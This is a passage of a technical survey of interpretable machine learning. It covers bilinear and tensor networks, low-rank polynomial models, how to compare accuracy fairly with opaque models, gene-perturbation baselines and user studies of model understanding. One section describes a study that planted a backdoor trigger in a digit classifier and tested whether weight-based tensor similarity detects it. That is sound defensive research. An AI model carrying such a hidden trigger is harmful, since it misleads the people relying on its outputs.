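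Bilinear transformers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU transformers. On the children's stories, a bilinear transformer reached a loss of 1.337, while a SwiGLU transformer reached 1.321 after the same amount of data, or 1.336 after the same computing time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, by gradually flattening its Swish curve into a straight line during further training. After 400 million more tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking.

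### Low-rank polynomials for tables of data

The sum of squares is also useful for ordinary tables, where the inputs already have names. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, add it to a linear model:

y = b + w·x + Σₖ λₖ(uₖ·x)²

They call such models SPAM and learn the λ's and u's directly. The coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ is 2 Σₖ λₖuₖᵢuₖⱼ, so a reader can calculate the effect of any pair. One of their data sets describes newsgroup messages by 146,016 word scores, which form over ten billion pairs. Learning a separate weight for each pair would be impractical, but each squared term needs only 146,016 weights and one λ. In practice, they take square roots of the inputs before forming products, which keeps the products on the same scale as the inputs. They can also add cubes to model interactions of three inputs.

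With interactions between pairs of inputs only, the model classified 84.7 per cent of the newsgroup messages correctly, against 84.9 per cent for a neural network. It scored 77.9 per cent at recognising bird species from attributes such as beak shape, against the neural network's 76.8, although another neural network had extracted the attributes from photographs and that step remained opaque. It did much worse than the neural network at predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, with 77.3 per cent against 96.9. Replacing each input with eight learned curves and allowing interactions between three inputs raised this to 94.1 per cent, but made the model much harder to read.

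Dubey and colleagues tested how much of such a model people can use by showing volunteers the most important terms of a prediction and asking which of two bird species the model had chosen. With seven terms, volunteers were right 71 per cent of the time for SPAM, 67 per cent for a linear model and 65 per cent for a neural network explained by local linear models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seven terms worked best of the lengths they tried, and longer lists made people less accurate. People can therefore read a model with thousands of pair effects at most one prediction at a time, and only if a few terms dominate.

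### Stacking bilinear layers

A bilinear layer computes squares and products of its inputs, and a second layer multiplies those together, giving products of up to four inputs. After L layers, the products involve up to 2ᴸ inputs. One can still write the whole network as a single tensor, a table with more than two axes. But three layers give products of up to eight inputs, and a general polynomial with such products has about 3 × 10¹⁹ coefficients for an image of 1,024 pixels, which is too many to store or read. In practice, one keeps the tensor in its factored form, as a tree of small tensors called a tensor network.

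In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to classify digits in photographs of house numbers. Networks with one, two, three and four layers classified 83.8, 84.2, 85.4 and 86.5 per cent of the digits correctly. Networks with the usual nonlinearity scored between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points higher at each depth, while a linear model scored only 23 per cent.

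To simplify the three-layer network, they first change coordinates layer by layer, from the input upwards, so that each layer except the last preserves lengths and angles when its inputs are treated as independent. They then work back from the output, computing how much each direction between two layers contributes to the whole tensor, and drop the directions that contribute least. This removed about 70 per cent of the directions without losing accuracy. Applying SVD to each layer separately had not revealed this structure, giving estimated effective sizes of 83 to 229 directions at the four junctions between layers, whereas the new method found 2 to 13.

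The simplified network was readable largely because it had little effective depth. Constant terms accounted for about 90 per cent of the size of the interactions in the first two layers, so those layers mostly added up their inputs, and only the third layer did much multiplying. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the third layer's eigenvectors back through the first two almost as if these were linear, and the resulting images looked like digits. They warn that deeper models may contain interactions across several layers that are harder to understand.

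Transformers also need a replacement for the formula that turns attention scores into percentages. Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores and multiplies them entry by entry. In *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found that a model with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4 per cent more data than a standard one to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and tuning, Riggs estimates that the bilinear model is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. Smaller versions did much worse, possibly because others had tuned the training settings for standard models of that size. The models also normalised part of the attention computation in a way that does not fit the tensor form.

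These transformers perform well but are still hard to interpret. Bilinear attention multiplies up to five activations together, and a bilinear layer doubles that number, so twelve layers of both can multiply 10¹² inputs together. Researchers still can't interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works on interpretability. One of them, TensorLens, writes an ordinary transformer as a single tensor, but the tensor is different for every text. For a text of 1,000 tokens with 1,000 numbers each, the tensor has 10¹² entries.

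Researchers can still use algebra to answer some questions about networks that nobody can interpret. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate the cosine similarity between two networks' tensors from their weights, one layer at a time, without writing out either tensor. The result equals the similarity of the networks' outputs averaged over random Gaussian inputs. It is 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, though their weights may differ.

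They tested whether this measure would reveal a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Partway through training a model on house numbers, they began labelling every image that contained a small black diamond as a 9. The trigger then worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal test images was still 81 per cent. For each measure of similarity, they calculated the average similarity between versions of the model saved on the same side of the change, then subtracted the average similarity between versions saved before and after it. A larger difference means a clearer signal of the change.

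| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensors of the whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but it requires knowing the trigger. The tensors showed that something had changed and that it concerned the digit 9, but not what the trigger looked like. The test used a one-layer network and required a saved version from before the change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the measure to a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers. It distinguished stages of training that other measures did not, but it did not show what the network had learned in each. Because the measure is an average over random inputs, two networks with a value close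 to 1 can still differ greatly on a particular input.

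## Comparing accuracy with opaque models

Linear models do far worse than neural networks at reading photographed house numbers, but on other tasks they are at least as accurate as opaque models. The loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model therefore depends on the task. Published figures also depend on how researchers ran the comparison, and an unfair set-up can easily produce a difference of several points.

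### What makes a comparison fair

Both models should get the same inputs, training cases and test cases. Benchmarks on microscope images of cells had given conflicting results on whether convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, are better than transformers. Di Caprio (2026) trained both under the same conditions in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*. Pretraining, meaning earlier training on other data, explained most of the reported advantage of convolutional networks. It raised scores by 3 to 4 points, while the best pretrained networks of the two types differed by less than half a point. Di Caprio also kept all cells from the same photograph on the same side of the split between training and test cases. Otherwise a model can do well on the test by recognising the photograph, and flexible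 models tend to gain more from such leaks because they can memorise more.

Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for each model, or giving each the same computing time. IGANN's designers reported that their additive model, whose curves come from neural networks, could beat explainable boosting machines, especially on small datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) often found the opposite, and attributes the earlier result to a setting that kept the boosting machines from using any pair tables. Analysts also have to choose settings on separate validation data. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time under each of 50 settings, with independent errors. On 200 test cases, the best of the 50 will typically score about 86 per cent, so tuning only one of the compared models on the test cases gives it an unfair advantage of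 about six points.

A trivial baseline, such as always predicting the mean or the most common answer, shows how much of a score takes no skill. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen studied predictions of how disturbing one gene in a cell changes the activity of others. One of their baselines gave the most common answer for each measured gene, regardless of which gene was disturbed, and was right 62 to 80 per cent of the time on curated benchmarks. Without that comparison, one could mistake a network's score of 75 per cent for knowledge of biology. The same baseline did far worse on the full, unfiltered data, so its success depended on how the curators had selected the cases.

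A difference in accuracy between two models may be due to chance. Suppose one model gets 168 of 200 test cases right and another gets 162. They might differ on 30 cases, with the better model right on 18 of these and the other on 12. Thirty fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 36 per cent of the time. The choice of training cases adds more chance variation, so it's best to repeat the comparison by refitting both models on several random splits of the data and comparing their accuracy within each split.

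Accuracy comparisons should use a metric that measures what the user needs. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You et al., 2026) tested 13 methods for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes and drugs. For single-gene disturbances, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was above 0.95 on most datasets, and the methods hardly differed. Most genes are about as active after a disturbance as before, so a method can score well without predicting any response. On this metric, the weakest disturbances looked easiest to predict, but the strongest looked easiest when Li and colleagues scored the predicted changes in activity instead.

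An estimate of the best achievable score shows how much a model could still improve. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a deep model whose predicted changes had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured ones, higher than the 0.37 the paper gives for experimental reproducibility. The model may still be below the limit. If two measurements each consist of the true value plus independent noise of equal size, and their correlation is r, the true value has a correlation of √r with either one. If 0.37 is a correlation of this kind, a perfect prediction would score about 0.61.

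### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age, income or number of past offences. On such data, Rudin says, logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, once the inputs are well prepared.

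Rudin gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that benchmarks with fixed data can't measure.

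Another example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model that Rudin describes as equally accurate. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is also less prone to typing errors because it needs less information. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

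In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted these defaults as well as opaque ones did.

These examples refute the claim that a trade-off always exists, but they don't show how often one does. Rudin chose them, and all three concern events that nobody can predict well. The failure of COMPAS to do better than three rules may also reflect COMPAS more than opaque models in general, although Rudin cites wider comparisons on re-arrest with similar results. The relative accuracy of the models also depends heavily on how the inputs are prepared. If an analyst spends weeks finding out that the ratio of debt to income matters, a linear model only needs to give that ratio a weight. A fair comparison would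 test both models with the same prepared inputs, and again without them.

### Many good models and a simple one among them

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name for cases where many different models predict about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models f in some class whose training error L satisfies

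L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

where θ is a tolerance the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 21 per cent.

The larger the Rashomon set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Proving that it does requires an assumption about how well simple models can approximate complex ones. Suppose every model in the class has a simple model within a certain distance of it. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of that radius, the simple model closest to the ball's centre must be in the set.

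The set of good models is usually hard to measure, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check. If several very different methods score about the same, the set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. They also studied 52 datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On all 52, training error fell at first as complexity increased, then levelled off while good models made up a shrinking share of the model class. The complexity at which the error levelled off was often a good choice.

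Even when opaque methods agree, a linear model may not match them. Suppose the outcome is the product of two inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. Many neural networks and collections of decision trees predict this outcome perfectly, but the best linear model predicts zero every time.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the argument often works for data about people. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events that no dataset records, such as finding a job. Suppose model A is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and model B in 15 per cent, and then 20 per cent of the outcomes are flipped at random. A is now wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent of cases and B in 29 per cent, so A's lead shrinks from five points to three. The measured error also becomes less certain, and with 500 test cases the standard error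 for A rises from 1.3 to 2.0 points.

Noise also makes complex models overfit more. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation will choose a simpler class of models, in which good models make up a larger share. Semenova and colleagues support these steps with proofs and experiments. When they added noise to the outcomes in four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, they found that good models made up a larger share of simpler classes.

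This reasoning applies to a given amount of data. With enough cases, an analyst can detect a three-point lead and fit a complex model without much overfitting. A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for readers, since a slightly different sample may lead to a model with different coefficients. Rudin sees a large set as giving experts the freedom to pick the model that makes most sense to them, but it also makes it easy for them to pick one that confirms what they already believe.

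### Tables of data

*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black-Box Counterparts?* (2024) is one of the more direct tests, comparing six methods on 110 tables. Its own method, the sparsity-ranked lasso, is a lasso that also considers squares and products of the inputs but penalises them more heavily. Random forests average many decision trees fitted to random samples of the data, while boosted trees add trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 50 per cent for guessing.

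| | Sparsity-ranked lasso | Ordinary lasso | Neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical outcomes: variance explained | 68.2% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| Numerical outcomes: within 5% of the best | 61.5% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 59.0% | 46.2% |
| Yes-or-no outcomes: AUC | 85.9% | 82.4% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Yes-or-no outcomes: within 5% of the best | 78.8% | 65.2% | 56.1% | 69.7% | 71.2% |

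The sparsity-ranked lasso was within 5 per cent of the best method on most datasets. (The paper's text puts this share at 69.7 per cent for datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, but the results table lists that figure for the random forest.) Its average scores were close to those of the tree methods. The ordinary lasso, which can fit only straight lines, was within 5 per cent of the best method on just over a third of the datasets with numerical outcomes.

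The study probably overstates how well the interpretable models compare. The designers of the sparsity-ranked lasso ran it and used standard settings for the opaque methods. The neural networks, for example, had only one to five hidden units. The tables were small, averaging 856 cases. The 5 per cent margin for counting scores as close is also generous, since an AUC of 86 would count as close to one of 90. For numerical outcomes, the random forest's lead of 3.8 points was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from −4 to 11, so the forest could have a substantial advantage. The forest was far ahead on a handful of tables.

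Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables, with up to 50 rounds of tuning for each. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with IGANN and a lasso with polynomial terms. Ordinary linear regression and the lasso were in the lowest group, though the lasso did no worse than linear regression with fewer inputs. When a single input was strongly correlated with the outcome, all methods did about equally well.

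For yes-or-no outcomes, the order was much less clear. Boosting machines led slightly and one simple method, naive Bayes, did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped. One reason may be that classification only requires the boundary to be in the right place. A straight line fitted to x³ between −1 and 1 is off by as much as 0.4, but it has the right sign everywhere, so it separates positive from negative outcomes perfectly.

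Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. They do show that curves and a few interactions, which a person can still inspect, can recover much of the accuracy a linear model loses.

Opaque models have also improved. TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, takes a whole training table as input and predicts the outcomes of new rows without further fitting. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, on classification tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in about three seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. Neither of the two studies above included such a model, so a method that came close to the best in those studies may not be close to the best available.

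Interpretable models can be much less accurate than opaque ones even when the inputs are meaningful. The model with pairwise interactions by Dubey and colleagues was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than a neural network at identifying the type of forest on a plot of land. The inputs, such as elevation and slope, are the kind that Rudin has in mind. But the dataset has more than half a million plots, and the network's accuracy of 97 per cent shows that the data contain little noise.

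### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of other genes respond. The roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes form about 200 million pairs, too many to test. Several groups have therefore trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

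Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep models with very simple alternatives. Their first test used cancer cells in which experimenters had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The deep models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline used only the single genes:

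prediction for A and B together = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

where each y lists the logarithms of all the measured genes' activity. If activating A raises a value by 1 and activating B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. Over five random splits, all seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

None of the deep models identified interactions, meaning cases where a gene pair's effect differs from the sum of the two genes' separate effects, better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The deep models should have had an advantage here over the additive baseline, which can't predict interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues detected interactions in only 5,035, or 4 per cent, of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene.

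The second test concerned single genes that had not been disturbed in any training experiment. Here the baseline was a low-rank model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

The linear model approximates a data matrix Y as GWPᵀ + b. Y has one row per measured gene and one column per experiment, and b contains the average of each row. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers from a principal component analysis of the training data. P describes each perturbed gene by its own row of G, and ridge regression fits the ten-by-ten matrix W. No deep model consistently beat this model, or even b alone. The best predictions came from the same linear model with P taken from a separate, larger set of gene-perturbation experiments.

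Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by asking the developers of the deep models to review their code. When one team's correction made its model worse, they reported the earlier, better result. They also noticed that the paper introducing scGPT, one of the deep models, had compared it with a linear model apparently set up to predict no change for any new gene. However, they mostly used default settings, and all four of their datasets came from cancer cell lines.

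Critics have focused on the metrics. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, point out that common metrics give high scores to a model that always predicts the average response. Suppose every disturbance changes four genes by (3, −3, 0, 0) because the procedure stresses the cells, and one disturbance adds (0, 0, 1, −1), for a total change of (3, −3, 1, −1). Predicting only the shared response gives a correlation of 0.95 with this total, even though the prediction uses no information about which gene was disturbed. *Systema* addresses this by measuring changes from the average disturbed cell instead of from untreated cells. In its tests on ten datasets, simple averages performed about as well as three established deep models.

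*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests 13 metrics on 14 datasets and counts a metric as well calibrated if it clearly separates a very good prediction from an uninformative one. On well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the mean and linear baselines, but beat the additive baseline only in some cases. The criticism of poorly calibrated metrics therefore applies most to comparisons with the mean, which makes the same prediction for every perturbation. It is a weaker explanation for the result for pairs, because the additive baseline makes a different prediction for each pair.

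*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 ICML paper, reconciles some of these findings by scoring each disturbance separately, which reveals an advantage of deep models that an average over all cases hides. On nine datasets, simple baselines captured nearly everything predictable in about 40 per cent of cases but did poorly in about 30 per cent. Deep models did better in those 30 per cent, which were mostly disturbances with an unusual response. They predicted which genes would change and in which direction, but not by how much.

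Results from late 2026 still vary. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), the training mean had a correlation of 0.267 with the measured changes, while the deep model GEARS scored 0.076, or 0.103 with an added step that spreads effects between related genes. *OCCAM* led 5 of 12 comparisons once simple baselines were included. When *OCCAM* and four other deep models made predictions for a cell type absent from their training data, their average errors in gene activity were at least ten times those of a baseline that assumed no response. *OCCAM* still distinguished the disturbances better than any simple baseline.

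Low rank may itself explain some of the failures. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) examines how two deep models represent a disturbance. An early layer represents it as one direction in a small space determined by the training examples, most clearly in one of the two models. Replacing that direction with the one for another disturbance makes the model predict the response to that other disturbance. Such a model is reliable only when the true response resembles one from training, so unsurprisingly it often does no better than a linear model.

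*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) provides the strongest evidence for deep models so far. Google DeepMind and its university partners trained CellGemma, a language model, on data from 564 million cells. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 per cent for the mean response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth. CellGemma starts from the mean response and predicts only the difference from it, so it does not have to learn the mean itself. The eight competing methods did not include the low-rank model that did best in 2025, so it is still unclear how much of the gain a linear model could match.

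### Recognising cell types

A related task is to identify a cell's type from its gene activity. Yesil Science's *Simple models beat complex AI in cell typing* (2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that compared logistic regression with scGPT on 1.3 million cells from six collections. The study scored them by macro F1, which balances missed cells against false alarms and counts every cell type equally. Using the same genes on breast cancer cells, logistic regression scored 0.993 and scGPT with further training for the task scored 0.975. On all six collections, the probabilities from logistic regression closely matched how often it was right. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by Boiarsky and colleagues that logistic regression with a lasso penalty was competitive with scGPT and another deep model.

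For each of these six collections, the training and test cells both came from that collection. In *scTab*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues trained models on 22.2 million cells from many tissues and concluded that recognising cell types across tissues requires nonlinear models. Their model kept improving with more data and more parameters. The two results are compatible. Within one tissue, a few genes may mark each cell type, and a weighted sum can use them directly. Across tissues, the same gene can indicate different cell types depending on which other genes are active, and a single weight can't represent that dependence.

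### Forecasting and recommendation

Linear models have also outperformed neural networks in forecasting. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng and colleagues (2022) predicted each future value of a series, such as electricity use, as a weighted sum of its past values. On nine datasets, this generally beat the specialised transformers of the time, often by a wide margin. Later that year, Nie and colleagues introduced PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments instead of single time points, and it had lower errors than the linear models on most of the same data. The linear models' earlier success therefore revealed a weakness in the previous transformers, but did not show that the series were linear.

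In recommendation, neural models were often compared with poorly tuned baselines. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods and reproduced seven. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users chose, often beat six of the seven, and the other did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. Rendle and colleagues (2020) tested matrix factorisation, which scores an item by multiplying each of its factor weights by the user's corresponding weight and adding the products. When carefully tuned, it beat a popular method that replaces this calculation with a neural network.

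Harald Steck, who later wrote about the arbitrary scale of cosine similarities, proposed an even simpler model in 2019. If X has one row per user and one column per item, the model predicts X by XB, where B holds a weight for every pair of items. The diagonal of B must be zero, since otherwise each item would simply predict itself. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, there is an exact solution:

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

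Bᵢⱼ = −Pᵢⱼ / Pⱼⱼ for i ≠ j

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. On two of three standard datasets, this model was more accurate than a widely used neural network. With 20,000 items, B has 400 million entries, but a reader can still look up which of a user's past choices contributed most to a recommendation. Because the model learns only from past choices, it can't recommend an item that nobody has chosen yet, while a network that takes item descriptions as input can.

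### Images and open-ended text

In an experiment by Dooms and colleagues, a linear model scored 23 per cent on images of house numbers, while ordinary neural networks scored more than 85 per cent. The linear model did only slightly better than always answering "1", which would score almost 20 per cent because that digit makes up about a fifth of the test images.

The main problem is that a single pixel has no fixed meaning, because house numbers can be light on dark or dark on light. If x is the pixel values of an image of a 3, measured from mid-grey, then −x is the same 3 with light and dark swapped. A linear model gives these two images scores of b + w·x and b − w·x, so any weights that raise one score lower the other by the same amount. Shifting the digit sideways causes a similar problem, because the strokes then fall on pixels with different weights.

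Linear models do much better on the MNIST digits, which are centred and white on black. In tests by LeCun and colleagues in 1998, a linear classifier identified 88 per cent of the digits correctly, but an early convolutional network identified 99 per cent, making about a twelfth as many errors.

A plain linear model also predicts text very poorly. In the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, the linear network had an error of 3.1 bits per character, which means it typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 12 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the best LSTM and switched network. Those were small networks from 2016, and today's language models can write whole programs. Simple models are much better at sorting text by topic, because words such as "goalkeeper" or "orbit" indicate a topic in almost any context.

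A linear model can do well on images if a neural network first turns the pixels into meaningful inputs. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. It then adds up the similarities with fixed weights, and is about as accurate as the network it was built from. A reader can follow the final sum, but many opaque layers compute the similarities.

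### When the extra complexity pays off

A rough calculation shows how noise, sample size and interactions determine which model wins. Suppose a linear model has 20 inputs and a richer model adds all 190 products of two inputs. In a least-squares fit, each extra weight adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error on new cases, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of training cases. If the products account for a variance of v in the outcome, including them removes an error of v. The richer model therefore predicts better when

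n > 190σ² / v

With σ² = 1 and v = 0.1, it needs about 1,900 cases. Raising the noise variance to 4 increases that to 7,600, while stronger interactions (v = 0.5, with σ² = 1) reduce it to about 380. Penalties and well-designed networks lower these thresholds because they don't fit a full weight to every possible interaction, but the thresholds still rise with noise and fall with interaction strength.

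Simple models do well on re-arrest and loan default because those outcomes are noisy. They also do well on the gene-pair data, where interactions are rare and there are only 62 pairs for training. The forest data have little noise and half a million cases, so a complex model has plenty of information to use. In images, almost all the information is in the interactions between pixels, so v is large from the start. Analysts can reduce v by constructing better inputs. For example, if the outcome depends on debt divided by income, adding that ratio as an input replaces a complicated interaction with a single weight.

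For a new problem, an analyst can fit a linear model, an additive model and a well-tuned opaque model to a quarter, half and all of the training data, and test them all on the same cases. If the opaque model's accuracy advantage grows with the amount of data, more data will probably increase it further. If the additive model eliminates most of the linear model's shortfall, that shortfall came mainly from curved effects of individual inputs. If only the opaque model does well, the analyst can look at the cases where its predictions differ most from the additive model's, since these may reveal a missing input or interaction that can be added by hand.

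## Testing whether people understand the model

People often choose a linear or additive model over an opaque one because they expect its users to understand it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and counting coefficients doesn't answer it. Researchers measure understanding by giving people tasks:

- Predict the model's output for a new case. If the model's output is m and the person guesses g, the simulation error is |m − g|.
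- Predict how the output changes when one input changes, for example how much a second bathroom adds to a price.
- Notice a bad prediction. The researcher includes cases where the model is badly wrong and checks whether people depart from it.
- Decide how far to rely on the model. If the person's final estimate is e, the deviation is |m − e|. If the person also gave an estimate e₀ before seeing m, the weight of advice is |e − e₀| / |m − e₀|.

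Someone who values a flat at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 100,000/300,000, or 0.33. A high weight is good only if the model is right, so it makes little sense to test reliance without also testing whether people notice the model's errors.

### House prices with the coefficients shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. The participants estimated the prices of flats in Manhattan with the help of a linear model. The version with two inputs was

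price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The version with eight inputs kept these numbers and added terms for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. The two versions' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the flats. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

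The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Four groups each had a different version of a model, which used two or eight inputs and had its coefficients shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. After ten practice flats, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

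People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing its output. People who saw eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none. On the ten ordinary flats, the group with two visible coefficients followed the model no more closely than the group with eight hidden ones, though the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 and could have missed a smaller one. Every group with a model estimated prices better than the group without one, but worse than the model itself.

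The last two flats were unusual. One was invented by the researchers and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The other flat had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People with a model priced this flat less accurately than people without one, but the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far they departed from its prediction.

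A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to match typical American ones, gave much the same results.

### Why visible coefficients could hide an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may distract people from the flat itself, and people may stick too closely to the guess they have just made of the model's output. Those who knew the formula guessed high for the unusual flat. The others guessed low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and this happened to pull their own estimates in the right direction.

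In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the flats before they heard about any model. The weight of advice was about the same for a model with two visible coefficients as for one with eight hidden coefficients, and people who saw the coefficients no longer did worse on the unusual flats. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no difference.

The fourth experiment tested 800 people on only the two-input model and did not ask them to guess the model's output. Showing the coefficients still made people accept more of the inflated price, so sticking to an earlier guess can't fully explain the effect. Half the participants also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them showing the coefficients had no significant effect.

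Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this information overload, which seems too strong a term for a formula with two coefficients and a constant. The formula may instead make the inflated price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to more than $1 million. The warning would help in either case, because it told people to take the odd layout into account. It also seems wise to ask users for their own estimate first and to flag unusual cases.

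The coefficients did help the researchers find the error, since they designed the unusual flats by looking at the coefficient for bathrooms and working out where the model would fail. Checking a model for weaknesses in this way is a different task from pricing one flat, and the experiments tested only pricing, with lay people and one kind of model.

### Data scientists and additive-model displays

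Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with an additive model and its curves, and five worked with SHAP, a tool that splits each prediction of an opaque model into one contribution per input.

The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, just as analysts sometimes fill in missing ages with the average. This produced a spike at 38 in the predictions. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One user of the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or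 suspicion counted as finding one. They rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

The curve showed the model accurately and the spike was visible, but the participants had no expectation to compare it with. One said it was hard to evaluate what the tool showed without a hypothesis, so it might help to have readers sketch the curve they expect before they see the real one.

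Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. In an additive model for a yes-or-no outcome, the height of an input's curve is the amount that input adds to the logarithm of the odds. Only 1.9 per cent of participants could accurately describe the score axis on such a curve or on SHAP's equivalent, and almost half misunderstood it completely. Many thought the score was the model's prediction. People may still be able to use a chart without being able to define its axis. Users of the additive model answered multiple-choice questions about the charts more accurately than users of SHAP, and they reported less mental effort.

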